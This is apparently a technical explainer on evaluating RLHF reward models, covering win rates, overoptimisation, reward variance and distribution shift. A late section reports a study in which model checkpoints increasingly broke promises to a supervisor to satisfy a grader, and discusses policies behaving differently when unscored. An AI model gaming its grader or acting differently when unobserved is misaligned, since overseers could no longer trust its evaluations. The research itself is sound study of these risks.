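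Ranking policies on the same prompts with the same reward model requires no reference, because c(x) affects all of them equally. For the same reason, we can compare two methods' generalisation gaps, even though neither gap means much alone. In the invented table in the first section, method A scored 0.9 on Reddit and 0.8 on news, while C scored 1.9 and 0.4. C led A by 1.0 on Reddit and trailed by 0.4 on news, so C's performance fell relative to A's if the reward model is equally reliable in both domains.

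Subtracting the reference's score also means that the result measures how much better a response is than the reference, rather than how good it is. Poor references on news would raise the policy's lead there, just as they would raise its win rate.

### From reward to log-odds

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the difference in reward translates directly into a chance of winning. Let p(x) be the probability that the judge prefers the policy's response to the reference. Then

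$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d(x)}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = e^{d(x)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = d(x)$$

Averaging both sides over prompts and responses gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_0)\big] = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}\right]$$

The mean reward difference is therefore the mean log-odds of winning, the logit version of the win rate discussed earlier. For example, a lead of 0.6 on every prompt means a 65 per cent chance of winning each comparison.

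The mean difference in reward between two models doesn't determine the win rate when the difference varies between prompts. *Users as Annotators* reports a mean gain of 1.88 over the base model and a win rate of 63 per cent. If the gain were 1.88 on every prompt and reward differences were log-odds of winning, the win rate would be 87 per cent. Probably either the gains were very uneven or the reward differences were not true log-odds.

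### When Bradley–Terry fails

The equation above requires response scores that reproduce the judge's preferences. According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), such scores exist if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Otherwise, training still produces scores, but they are a compromise and can rank two responses in the wrong order.

Suppose judges prefer summary U to V 55 per cent of the time and V to W 90 per cent of the time, and are evenly split between U and W. The log-odds around the cycle are 0.2, 2.2 and 0, which sum to 2.4. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put V first because it does well against W. These scores predict that V beats U about 60 per cent of the time, but it wins only 45 per cent. A policy that always writes V would have a higher mean reward than one that always writes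 U, but would lose most head-to-head comparisons with it.

The reward model's fit is a compromise that depends on which pairs the researchers collected. With more comparisons between U and V, the fit would move closer to the true preference between them. A mean reward difference therefore describes the fitted model's predictions, which may not match the judge's choices.

Preferences can fit the Bradley–Terry model well even when the resulting scores don't measure quality. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* notes that a consistent preference for concise answers or familiar formats fits the model perfectly.

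### Ten prompts, two policies

Even when the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, different summaries of the same scores can rank policies differently. Suppose a test has ten prompts, and the reference response scores 0 on each.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | +0.5 on nine prompts, −6 on one | −0.5 on six prompts, +3 on four |
| Prompts on which it outscores the reference | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
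| Mean score | −0.15 | +0.90 |
| Average win probability | 56% | 61% |

In the last row, a score of +0.5 gives a win probability of 62 per cent and a score of −6 gives 0.2 per cent. A's average is therefore (9 × 0.622 + 0.002)/10, or 56 per cent. B's scores give probabilities of 38 and 95 per cent, which average to 61 per cent.

A is far ahead in wins because a win count ignores margins. Each of A's nine wins is narrow, and a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model would reverse more than a third of them. B's six losses are equally narrow, but its four wins are nearly certain. The mean score and the average win probability both reflect these margins, and B ranks first on both.

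A's mean score is still below 0, which ranks it below the reference, but its average win probability is above 50 per cent, which ranks it above. One very bad response can lower the mean by any amount, but it can lose at most one comparison in ten. If A's worst score were −12 instead of −6, its mean would fall from −0.15 to −0.75, and its average win probability would hardly change.

The mean is therefore useful for detecting rare disasters. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) describes a choice between an action that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic and one that is always mediocre. That choice depends on how strongly people prefer one outcome to another, as well as on which they prefer. Preference labels don't record strength, so a reward model has to infer it from how its training comparisons relate to one another. This means the −6 that determines A's mean may be the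 least reliable number in the test, so a developer should read that response before rejecting A.

The average win probability estimates the win rate a judge would report, but it depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling the reward model's scores would raise A's average to 66 per cent and lower B's to 56, reversing their order. The order by mean score and each policy's number of wins would stay the same. Average win probabilities are therefore trustworthy only if someone has checked that responses with a 1-point lead win about 73 per cent of the time.

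Counting wins doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doesn't change which response scores higher. It suits a judge who reliably notices small differences, or a reward model that ranks responses more reliably than it measures the gaps between them. However, a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 5.

Zhang and Ranganath show that, if the Bradley–Terry model holds, the policy that always gives the highest-scoring response is the best possible one under every version of the win rate and against every reference. The policies in a results table are never that good, so their order still depends on the choice of measure.

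### How papers report reward

The raw mean reward is the simplest figure and is enough to rank policies on one set of prompts. Normalised scores subtract a reference average, and some also divide by a standard deviation to make different reward models more comparable. Papers also report a reward-model win rate, usually the share of prompts on which the policy outscores the reference. *InfAlign* (2024) reports both this kind of win rate and the raw mean.

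| Measure | Comparable between prompt sets? | Comparable between reward models? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw mean | No | No |
| Mean minus the reference's mean | Yes, relative to the reference | No |
| The same, divided by a standard deviation | Only with the same divisor | Roughly |
| Share of prompts won | Yes, relative to the reference | Yes, as a count, though the models may disagree |

Dividing each set's scores by their own standard deviation can change which set shows the larger lead. In the earlier example, the policy led the reference by 0.6 on Reddit and 1.0 on news. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 on Reddit and 2.5 on news, the leads become 0.5 and 0.4, and the policy now seems to do better on Reddit. Using one divisor for both sets keeps the original order.

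The choice of zero point can also affect the error bars. For Bradley–Terry scores fitted to a tournament, *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) recommends making the scores sum to zero, because this minimises their total variance. The choice does not change the differences between scores.

### Do reward scores and judges agree?

Reward scores and win rates mostly agreed in an early comparison. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) trained models on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's Helpfulness and Harmlessness data using several methods, including PPO and RLOO. RLOO samples k responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. They measured the models' mean reward on 1,000 test prompts and had GPT-4 compare the same models' responses with reference responses.

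RLOO with four samples had higher rewards than PPO, and its win rates were 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 percentage points higher in the three settings. The researchers report one case where reward and win rate disagreed. With a Pythia model on the dialogue data, RLOO won 47.6 per cent of comparisons with two samples and 43.7 per cent with four, a difference that could be due to chance.

Response length may explain some of the agreement. In the dialogue setting with a Llama model, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens and four-sample RLOO's averaged 60.6, so both measures may have favoured the longer answers. Length can't explain all of the agreement, since DPO's responses were the longest, averaging 104 tokens, but won slightly less often than RLOO's.

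*GOPO* (2026) tests more directly whether equal rewards mean equal quality. It compares GRPO with a variant that trains on the ranking of rewards, at the point where the variant reaches GRPO's final reward on held-out prompts. If the two models are then equal in quality, a judge should prefer each half the time. GPT-5 preferred the variant 53 per cent of the time on general chat and 50 per cent on Reddit summaries.

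Other recent results differ. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs*, Azmat, Abbas and colleagues (2025) had instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models correct the responses of unaligned models, then measured how often the corrected version beat the original. A panel of three language-model judges and a panel of three reward models each decided by majority. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, the judges gave Llama's corrections a win rate of 95.2 per cent and Mistral's 94.4, while the reward models gave them 75.3 and 86.3. The judges therefore ranked Llama higher and the reward models ranked Mistral higher. The two panels also ranked the models in opposite orders on two of the other five benchmarks, though the reward models' gaps there were less than 2 points.

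Azmat and colleagues asked the panel of language-model judges which response was free of harmful content, while the panel of reward models scored general quality. Most TruthfulQA answers are unlikely to be harmful, so a test for harm can't separate the two correctors well.

Different criteria may also explain a result in *VC-Soup* (2026), where a DPO variant that combines several training losses sometimes had competitive reward scores but low win rates with GPT-4 as judge. The paper suggests that the reward models had learned from preferences that differed from GPT-4's. It also suggests that the variant had learned to score higher while writing less natural responses. Having people label a sample of the pairs on which GPT-4 and the reward models disagreed would help to separate the two explanations, since people would agree with GPT-4 if the high scores came from flaws in the reward models.

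## Reward scores after a policy has been trained on them

A reward score is weaker evidence of quality once a developer has trained the policy to raise it. Suppose a developer trains one policy with SFT and another with PPO, then scores both with the reward model that PPO used, called the proxy. The PPO policy will almost certainly score higher, whether or not people would prefer its responses.

### How selection favours errors

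A proxy score can be split into the response's true quality and an error. If a policy was developed without the proxy, the errors should roughly cancel out across its responses, so its mean score is a fair estimate of its mean quality. After training on the proxy, the mean score is no longer a fair estimate, because training towards high scores reinforces both good responses and responses the proxy overrates.

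Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the simplest case. Let the quality X and the error Z be independent and normally distributed, both with mean 0. The expected quality of a response with proxy score s is then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X + Z = s] = s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

Suppose quality and error both have variance 1, and best-of-16 picks the summary with the highest proxy score. That score averages 2.50, of which 1.25 is quality and 1.25 is error. Picking by true quality would give an average quality of 1.77.

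In this simple case, quality rises whenever the proxy score does, only more slowly, so a developer would waste some effort on the proxy's errors but never make the policy worse. But in experiments, Gao and colleagues found that quality rises and then falls, which they call overoptimisation. They attribute the fall mainly to the proxy becoming less reliable as the policy's responses change.

### Drift away from the reward model's training data

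Suppose people prefer longer summaries up to 40 tokens and shorter ones beyond that. The SFT model writes summaries of 20 to 40 tokens, and people label pairs of them. A reward model that learns "longer is better" gets every pair right. PPO then trains the policy on this reward model, and the summaries grow to 60 tokens. Past 40 tokens, the reward model's score keeps rising while people like the summaries less.

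*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes the change in a policy's responses during training as covariate shift, meaning that a model's inputs change while the correct answer for each input stays the same. Here the prompts and people's preferences stay fixed, and only the responses change. A policy can therefore learn to produce responses that its reward model scores inaccurately, even on in-domain prompts.

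Their argument compares two versions of the reward model. Let θ° be the parameters that best fit people's preferences between responses from the SFT model, and θ* the parameters that best fit their preferences between responses from the current policy π. Write 𝓛_π for the average loss on pairs of responses from π. By definition,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^{\circ}) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi}(\theta^{*})$$

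The two sides are normally equal only at the start, when π is still the SFT model. PPO keeps using θ° after that, although θ* would be more accurate. More labels on SFT responses don't close the gap, just as more data points don't help a straight line follow a curve outside the range of those points. The argument assumes that the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly. Otherwise, one set of parameters would fit everywhere, and training on unlimited data would find it.

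Ackermann and colleagues' remedy is to retrain the reward model during PPO on the original labels, giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is likely to write:

$$w = \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)\,\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_c\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_r\mid x)}$$

If training has made the chosen summary three times as probable and the rejected summary half as probable, the pair gets a weight of 1.5. With a small Pythia model on Reddit summaries, PPO won 62.9 per cent of comparisons with the reference summaries, and the new method won 73.6 per cent after two retrainings. A larger reward model produced the training labels and also picked the winners in these comparisons.

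It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the weights. Raw weights vary wildly, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which meant that a pair that had become a million times as probable counted less than 2 per cent more than before. The method also moves the KL penalty's anchor from the SFT model to the latest policy. In a separate run, moving the anchor without retraining the reward model raised the win rate from 59.6 to 67.5 per cent, and also retraining the reward model once raised it only to 68.6. The original reward model was evidently still useful further from the SFT model than the first penalty had let the policy go.

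### The "gold" experiment

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know the true quality of many responses. Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward model, as the truth instead of paying people to label the responses. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as the better one, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, with best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the proxy and gold scores.

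The gold scores followed simple formulas in d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculate the KL divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n instead of measuring it.

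The gain for best-of-n peaks where the slope, α − 2βd, equals zero. At that point d = α/(2β) and the gain is α²/(4β). With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 and about 1,400 samples per prompt. Best-of-16 already achieves a gain of 0.99, and with 60,000 samples the gain falls to 1.16.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. The table uses α = 0.6 and β = 0.2, again for illustration.

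| KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.17 |
| 55 | 7.4 | 1.48 (peak) |
| 150 | 12.2 | 1.21 |
| 403 | 20.1 | 0 |

The policies at KL divergences of 10 and 150 are about equally good. But Gao and colleagues found that the proxy score eventually rises roughly in proportion to d, so the later policy's proxy score would have improved almost four times as much. At a divergence of 403, the policy is no better than when it started, even though its proxy score is the highest in the table.

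The best-of-n formula, chosen from results with up to 1,000 samples, correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policies could train on them for longer before quality fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so two methods at equal KL divergence haven't been optimised equally. They also found that a stronger KL penalty acted only like early stopping and didn't improve the gold score at a given KL divergence from the starting policy, though they warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

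The averages are smoother than the results for any one prompt. The table below shows the answers that best-of-n chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" using a proxy with 12 million parameters.

| Samples | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused paragraph about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
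| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer is a sponge, but the proxy ranks a tornado above it, and the gold model ranks a pothole above it. The gold model also makes mistakes, but this experiment treats its rankings as correct.

### DPO and the amount of preference data

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) uses win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores, for DPO and related methods. The overoptimisation formula for reinforcement learning fits these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for length in the training objective did not remove the decline in win rate and may have made it worse. The ranking of two DPO variants can therefore depend on when each stopped training.

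Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model responses as having normally distributed quality with standard deviation σ, and prove that no policy can improve on its starting point by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

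where K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger K can't raise the limit. With p = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7 for 300,000 comparisons and 11.0 for 3 million. Ten times the data therefore raises the limit on improvement by only 12 per cent.

To test this, they repeated the gold experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, scoring up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gold score grew in line with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this fit explained 99 per cent of the variation, compared with 57 per cent for a straight line in M. Log M fitted that proxy's results almost equally well, so the square root is less certain than the general pattern of sharply diminishing returns.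 When the labels contained realistic noise, the fit explained about 95 per cent of the variation.

The experiment covers best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning that reweights existing samples, but no trained policies. Each prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset, with 600 comparisons, covered two prompts, while the largest covered 1,000 prompts. Some of the benefit credited to more comparisons may come from more varied prompts.

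### Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

If errors in the reward model cause overoptimisation, choosing the most accurate reward model seems the obvious precaution. Developers usually measure accuracy with a benchmark such as RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) show in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model's accuracy isn't enough for reinforcement learning. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but training also depends on how far apart they are. Suppose a policy usually writes one of three summaries. A reward model that scores them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 may rank them correctly, but it provides only a weak signal for changing the policy. One that scores them 0, 2 and 1 puts one pair in the wrong order but pushes the policy firmly away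 from the worst summary.

Training raises the expected reward slowly when the scores vary little across the responses the policy is likely to generate. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount grows at least in proportion to the variance of these scores (the reward variance) to the power −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. The result applies to both the gold reward and the proxy, however accurate the reward model is.

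The researchers tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and RLOO. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from other models. A sixth ranked every pair as the gold model did, but its scores were compressed. They put all the reward models on a common scale so that larger numbers alone could not give a model higher variance.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
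|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% |
| Trained half on the policy's responses | 0.555 | 64.0% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 58.7% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% |
| Gold model | 0.256 | 100% |

The reward model that ranked responses perfectly improved the policy more slowly than less accurate ones did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one proxy raised the gold score faster than training on the gold score itself. After one pass, the rise in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with an average of variance and accuracy.

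The negative correlation shouldn't be taken as a general rule, because it comes from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow. The results also concern training speed. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell, and the more accurate reward models reached a given gold score with less KL divergence. Accuracy matters more in a long training run than in a short one, where variance matters most.

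Reward variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. Razin and colleagues confirmed this with four public reward models and several starting policies. The model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in proxy score, without a matching rise in gold score. If the researchers had looked only at proxy scores, they would have picked the least accurate of the four models as the best one for training.

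*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared best-of-n with PPO. Its benchmark mostly tests whether a reward model can pick one correct response out of four. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with best-of-16 results on seven other tests, including mathematics, coding and *AlpacaEval*.

The link between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of the resulting policy was much weaker for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy, Tülu 3 SFT, with 17 reward models. It averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training, and a DPO version averaged 60.3. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced policies about as good as the DPO version, as long as the reward model suited the policy being trained.

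Some reward models with higher benchmark scores did worse because they didn't suit the PPO training setup. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different lineages, for example when the reward model started from Meta's Llama Instruct and the policy from Tülu, even though both descend from the same base model. Results also dropped when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a top reward model's training recipe on their own model, rather than download the reward model itself.

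Best-of-n is probably less sensitive to errors in the reward scores because it stays close to the starting policy. By Gao and colleagues' formula, best-of-16 has a KL divergence of 1.8 from that policy. Best-of-n also only needs the scores to rank responses correctly, regardless of how far apart the scores are, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

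Win rates show a similar pattern. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained reward models of 7 to 72 billion parameters for their own models. Reward models with low RewardBench scores usually led to poorly aligned policies, but the one with the highest score didn't always give the best result on Arena-Hard. They suggest that scores above 90 are too close to the ceiling to be informative, and their four main candidates scored between 92.0 and 95.2. At that level, a weakness that a policy can exploit may matter more than a point or two of accuracy.

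Policies trained on the 7-billion-parameter reward model exploited a weakness in it, raising their reward by writing longer responses. Policies trained on the 72-billion-parameter model kept a much steadier length. Correcting Arena-Hard scores for length and formatting lowered them considerably more for policies trained on the smaller model. In one comparison, a change that let training on the smaller model continue for 950 steps instead of 550 raised the Arena-Hard score from 48.7 to 50.8 but lowered the corrected score from 46.6 to 45.8. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they are what one would expect if the extra training mostly taught style.

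### Scoring with an independent reward model

The usual remedy is to score the finished policies with an independent reward model, one that wasn't used to train them. If the training reward model overrates summaries that end with a question and the independent model doesn't, a policy that has learned to end with questions won't get an inflated score in the evaluation.

Scoring with an independent reward model corrects only for errors that it doesn't share with the proxy model. Suppose each model's score is the sum of the true quality, an error shared by both models, and an error of its own, all independent and normally distributed with mean 0. The quality has a variance of 1 and each error a variance of 0.5, so a proxy score has a variance of 2. If selection raises the mean proxy score by 2, true quality rises by 2 × 1/2 = 1, and the independent score rises by 2 × 1.5/2 = 1.5. The independent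 score therefore still overstates the improvement by 0.5, half as much as the proxy score does. If all of the error were shared, it would overstate the improvement by as much as the proxy score.

Reward models can share errors because developers often train them on the same public preference datasets, starting from the same few families of language models. If the people who labelled the data liked confident answers too much, every reward model trained on those labels may overrate confidence. Gao and colleagues list correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not carry over to real training. Their experiment also leaves out the difference between what labellers choose and what people want, because the gold model's choices are correct by definition.

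A language-model judge can also share the proxy reward model's errors. On Arena-Hard, the judge seems to have rewarded some of the same length and style features as the 7-billion-parameter reward model, so the raw win rate showed only part of the problem. Agreement between a reward score and a win rate is therefore reassuring only if the reward model and the judge have different biases.

In Malik and colleagues' results, PPO worked better with a reward model from the policy's own lineage. For evaluation, a reward model with a different base model and different preference data is better, because it is less likely to share the training reward model's errors. Some human labels on the final policies' responses are still needed to find errors that all the reward models share. Labels on the SFT model's responses may not reveal these errors, because the SFT model may rarely write responses that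 expose them.

### Policies that aim at the grader

In the cases discussed so far, the policy learns habits that the proxy wrongly rewards. Gao and colleagues also considered a policy that deliberately manipulates its reward model. They thought the models of 2022 were too weak to do this, and warned that their formulas might not hold for more capable ones.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for a related tendency they call reward-seeking, which is how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output, whether a reward model or a program. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training.

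Ordinary behaviour can't reveal reward-seeking when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Telling the model in its prompt that the grader and developer disagree doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the test. The researchers instead fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies coding tasks that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

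| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. In 14 coding tests with conflicts over style, such as single or double quotation marks, later checkpoints also followed the grader's preference over that of users or developers more often. Behaviour changed comparatively little when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and safety training might have changed the outcome. In a separate experiment with the open model gpt-oss-120b, a version trained to cheat on tests shifted towards the grader's supposed preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original.

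A small policy trained to summarise Reddit posts is unlikely to reason about its grader, but if a policy does, an independent reward model is a weaker safeguard, even one that shares none of the proxy's errors. The policy could work out what the new evaluator is likely to reward and write for that, then behave differently when it believes nobody is scoring it. Højmark and colleagues make the same point about alignment tests, where a high score may not distinguish a well-aligned model from one that is good at pleasing graders.

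## What makes a prompt out-of-domain, and how reward models cope

An out-of-domain test changes the prompts, and often also the responses and the standard for judging them, whereas policy drift during PPO training changes only the responses.

### Three kinds of shift

A preference record comes from three steps. Someone picks a prompt, one or two sources write a pair of responses, and a judge chooses between them. The probability of a record in which the judge prefers y₁ to y₂ is therefore a product of three factors:

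$$\rho(x)\,\cdot\,\mu(y_1,y_2\mid x)\,\cdot\,P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)$$

Here ρ is the distribution of prompts, μ is the distribution of response pairs for a given prompt, and P is the probability that the judge prefers y₁. Each factor can change between training and test.

Prompt shift is a change in ρ, as when a reward model trained on Reddit posts has to score summaries of news articles. Response shift is a change in μ while the prompts stay the same, as when a newer model summarises those Reddit posts. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) defines these two shifts the same way. Preference shift is a change in P, so that judges who see the same prompt and the same two responses choose differently. For the first-date post, a friend might prefer the summary that mentions the man's nerves, while an editor might prefer the one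 with more facts.

Under preference shift, a rule that helps a reward model on one dataset can hurt it on another. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, report that the preferred response is the longer one in 59 per cent of pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness data, but in only 34 per cent in RAIL, a harmlessness dataset. A reward model that always chose the longer response would do better than guessing on the first dataset and much worse than guessing on the second. The datasets also differ in their prompts and responses, so this comparison doesn't isolate preference shift.

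Prompts rarely change without the responses changing too. A summary of a news article has to be about the news, even if the same model writes it. A policy under test receives only the new prompts, but the reward model has to score the new responses as well, and its scores may reflect a standard that no longer applies.

### Hard cases

A held-out split of the training set is the clearest in-domain test, as long as the split is random. If a developer trains on posts from one year and holds out posts from the next, the test also includes a shift over time.

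A public benchmark can resemble the training prompts so closely that "out-of-domain" means little more than "from another dataset". In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on solutions to school word problems (GSM8K) and competition problems (MATH). They tested the models on five other sets of maths problems, most of which also contain short word problems. A standard reward model chose the better solution in 67.9 per cent of in-domain pairs and 83.0 per cent of out-of-domain pairs, a generalisation gap of −15.1 points. The most likely explanation is that most of the new problems were easier. On GSM-Hard, which puts larger numbers into GSM8K problems, accuracy was only 60.8 per cent.

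A new topic in a familiar format is harder to classify. Karouzos and colleagues move from engineering questions to cooking questions, but the website and the style of answer stay the same. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) separates changes in wording or difficulty within a domain from changes of domain, but the move to cooking could count as either, depending on how broadly one defines the domain. In practice, the outcome depends on what the reward model has learned. If it rewards clear step-by-step instructions, it should cope with recipes, but if it rewards the vocabulary of circuits, it won't.

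The last hard case is a task missing from the alignment data but common in pretraining. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, built 69 distribution shifts to test reward models. After they fine-tuned LLaMA-30B to judge answers to Python programming instructions, it chose the better answer to 84 per cent of questions about US history, where guessing would give 50 per cent. History is out-of-domain relative to the Python data, but the pretraining data presumably included a great deal of it.

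That result is weaker than it looks, because Clymer and colleagues found that their reward models typically preferred responses with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model finds predictable. Good answers to ordinary questions are often predictable, so this preference works on both history and Python, but it fails when the right answer is unusual. In one set of tests, prompts mentioned a reward, such as $100, for disobeying an instruction, and reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient response. A high score on a task familiar from pretraining therefore doesn't show that the reward model has learned the intended standard.

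### How to measure a shift

Measuring how far apart two sets of prompts are is more informative than a yes-or-no label. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, mainly use two measures. Both first turn each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content.

MAUVE groups similar embeddings into clusters and compares how often prompts from each set fall into each cluster. If P and Q are the two distributions, it forms the mixtures λP + (1 − λ)Q for values of λ between 0 and 1, and measures how far P and Q are from each mixture. These distances trace a curve, and the area under it is the score. A score of 1 means the two sets look identical, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap.

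The Δ-score measures how typical the new prompts are of the old ones. It gives every prompt a depth, D, which is higher the closer the prompt is to the centre of the training distribution P. It then takes a random training prompt X and a random new prompt Y:

$$\Delta = \Pr\big[D(X,P) \le D(Y,P)\big]$$

Suppose three training prompts have depths of 3, 5 and 7, and three new ones have depths of 2, 4 and 6. The new prompt is deeper in three of the nine possible pairs of new and training prompts, so the score is 0.33. Without any shift it would be 0.5. The measure can miss shifts, since prompts can become narrower without becoming less typical. For example, if every new prompt were a copy of the most typical training prompt, the score would be 1.

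Neither measure shows whether a shift does any harm. Researchers can find out by training a second model on data that match the test and seeing how much better it does. Clymer and colleagues call this second model's accuracy "target-tuned capability", and report a reward model's accuracy as a share of it. If a reward model gets 84 per cent on history questions and one tuned on history gets 90, the first has 93 per cent of the accuracy that seems possible.

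Training a second reward model on data from the test domain separates the effect of a domain shift from the difficulty of the test. Le and colleagues trained a Llama reward model with 8 billion parameters on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences about helpfulness. It scored 79.3 per cent on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs and 61.0 per cent on Anthropic's helpfulness data, a generalisation gap of 18.3 points. The same base model trained on Anthropic's data scored only 72.6 per cent on that data. About 6.7 points of the gap therefore come from a harder test or noisier labels, and about 11.6 from the shift.

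The same method can detect a loss from domain shift even when a reward model scores higher out-of-domain than in-domain. A Qwen reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data scored 71.3 per cent in-domain and 75.2 per cent on UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 labelled. A Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback scored 77.4 per cent there, so the shift lowered the score by about 2 points.

### Natural shifts in what users ask

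Seegmiller and Preum used this kind of comparison on real users' prompts from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations between users and OpenAI models. They kept the first prompt and response from about 479,000 English conversations and divided them in three ways.

For shifts over time, they sorted the prompts into 12 equal periods, which they call months. For shifts between users, they formed eight groups by when people started using the service and how many prompts they sent per day. For shifts between regions, they used nine places, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. This gave 192 combinations of training and test data.

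For each combination, they fine-tuned two copies of the same base model on WildChat responses. They trained one copy on shifted data, such as prompts from Tokyo, and the other, which they call the oracle, on data that matched the test, such as prompts from California. GPT-4o then compared the two models' responses to 100 California prompts that neither had seen. The table shows how the model trained on shifted data did against the oracle, averaged over three base models of 7 to 14 billion parameters.

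| Shift | MAUVE | Δ-score | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
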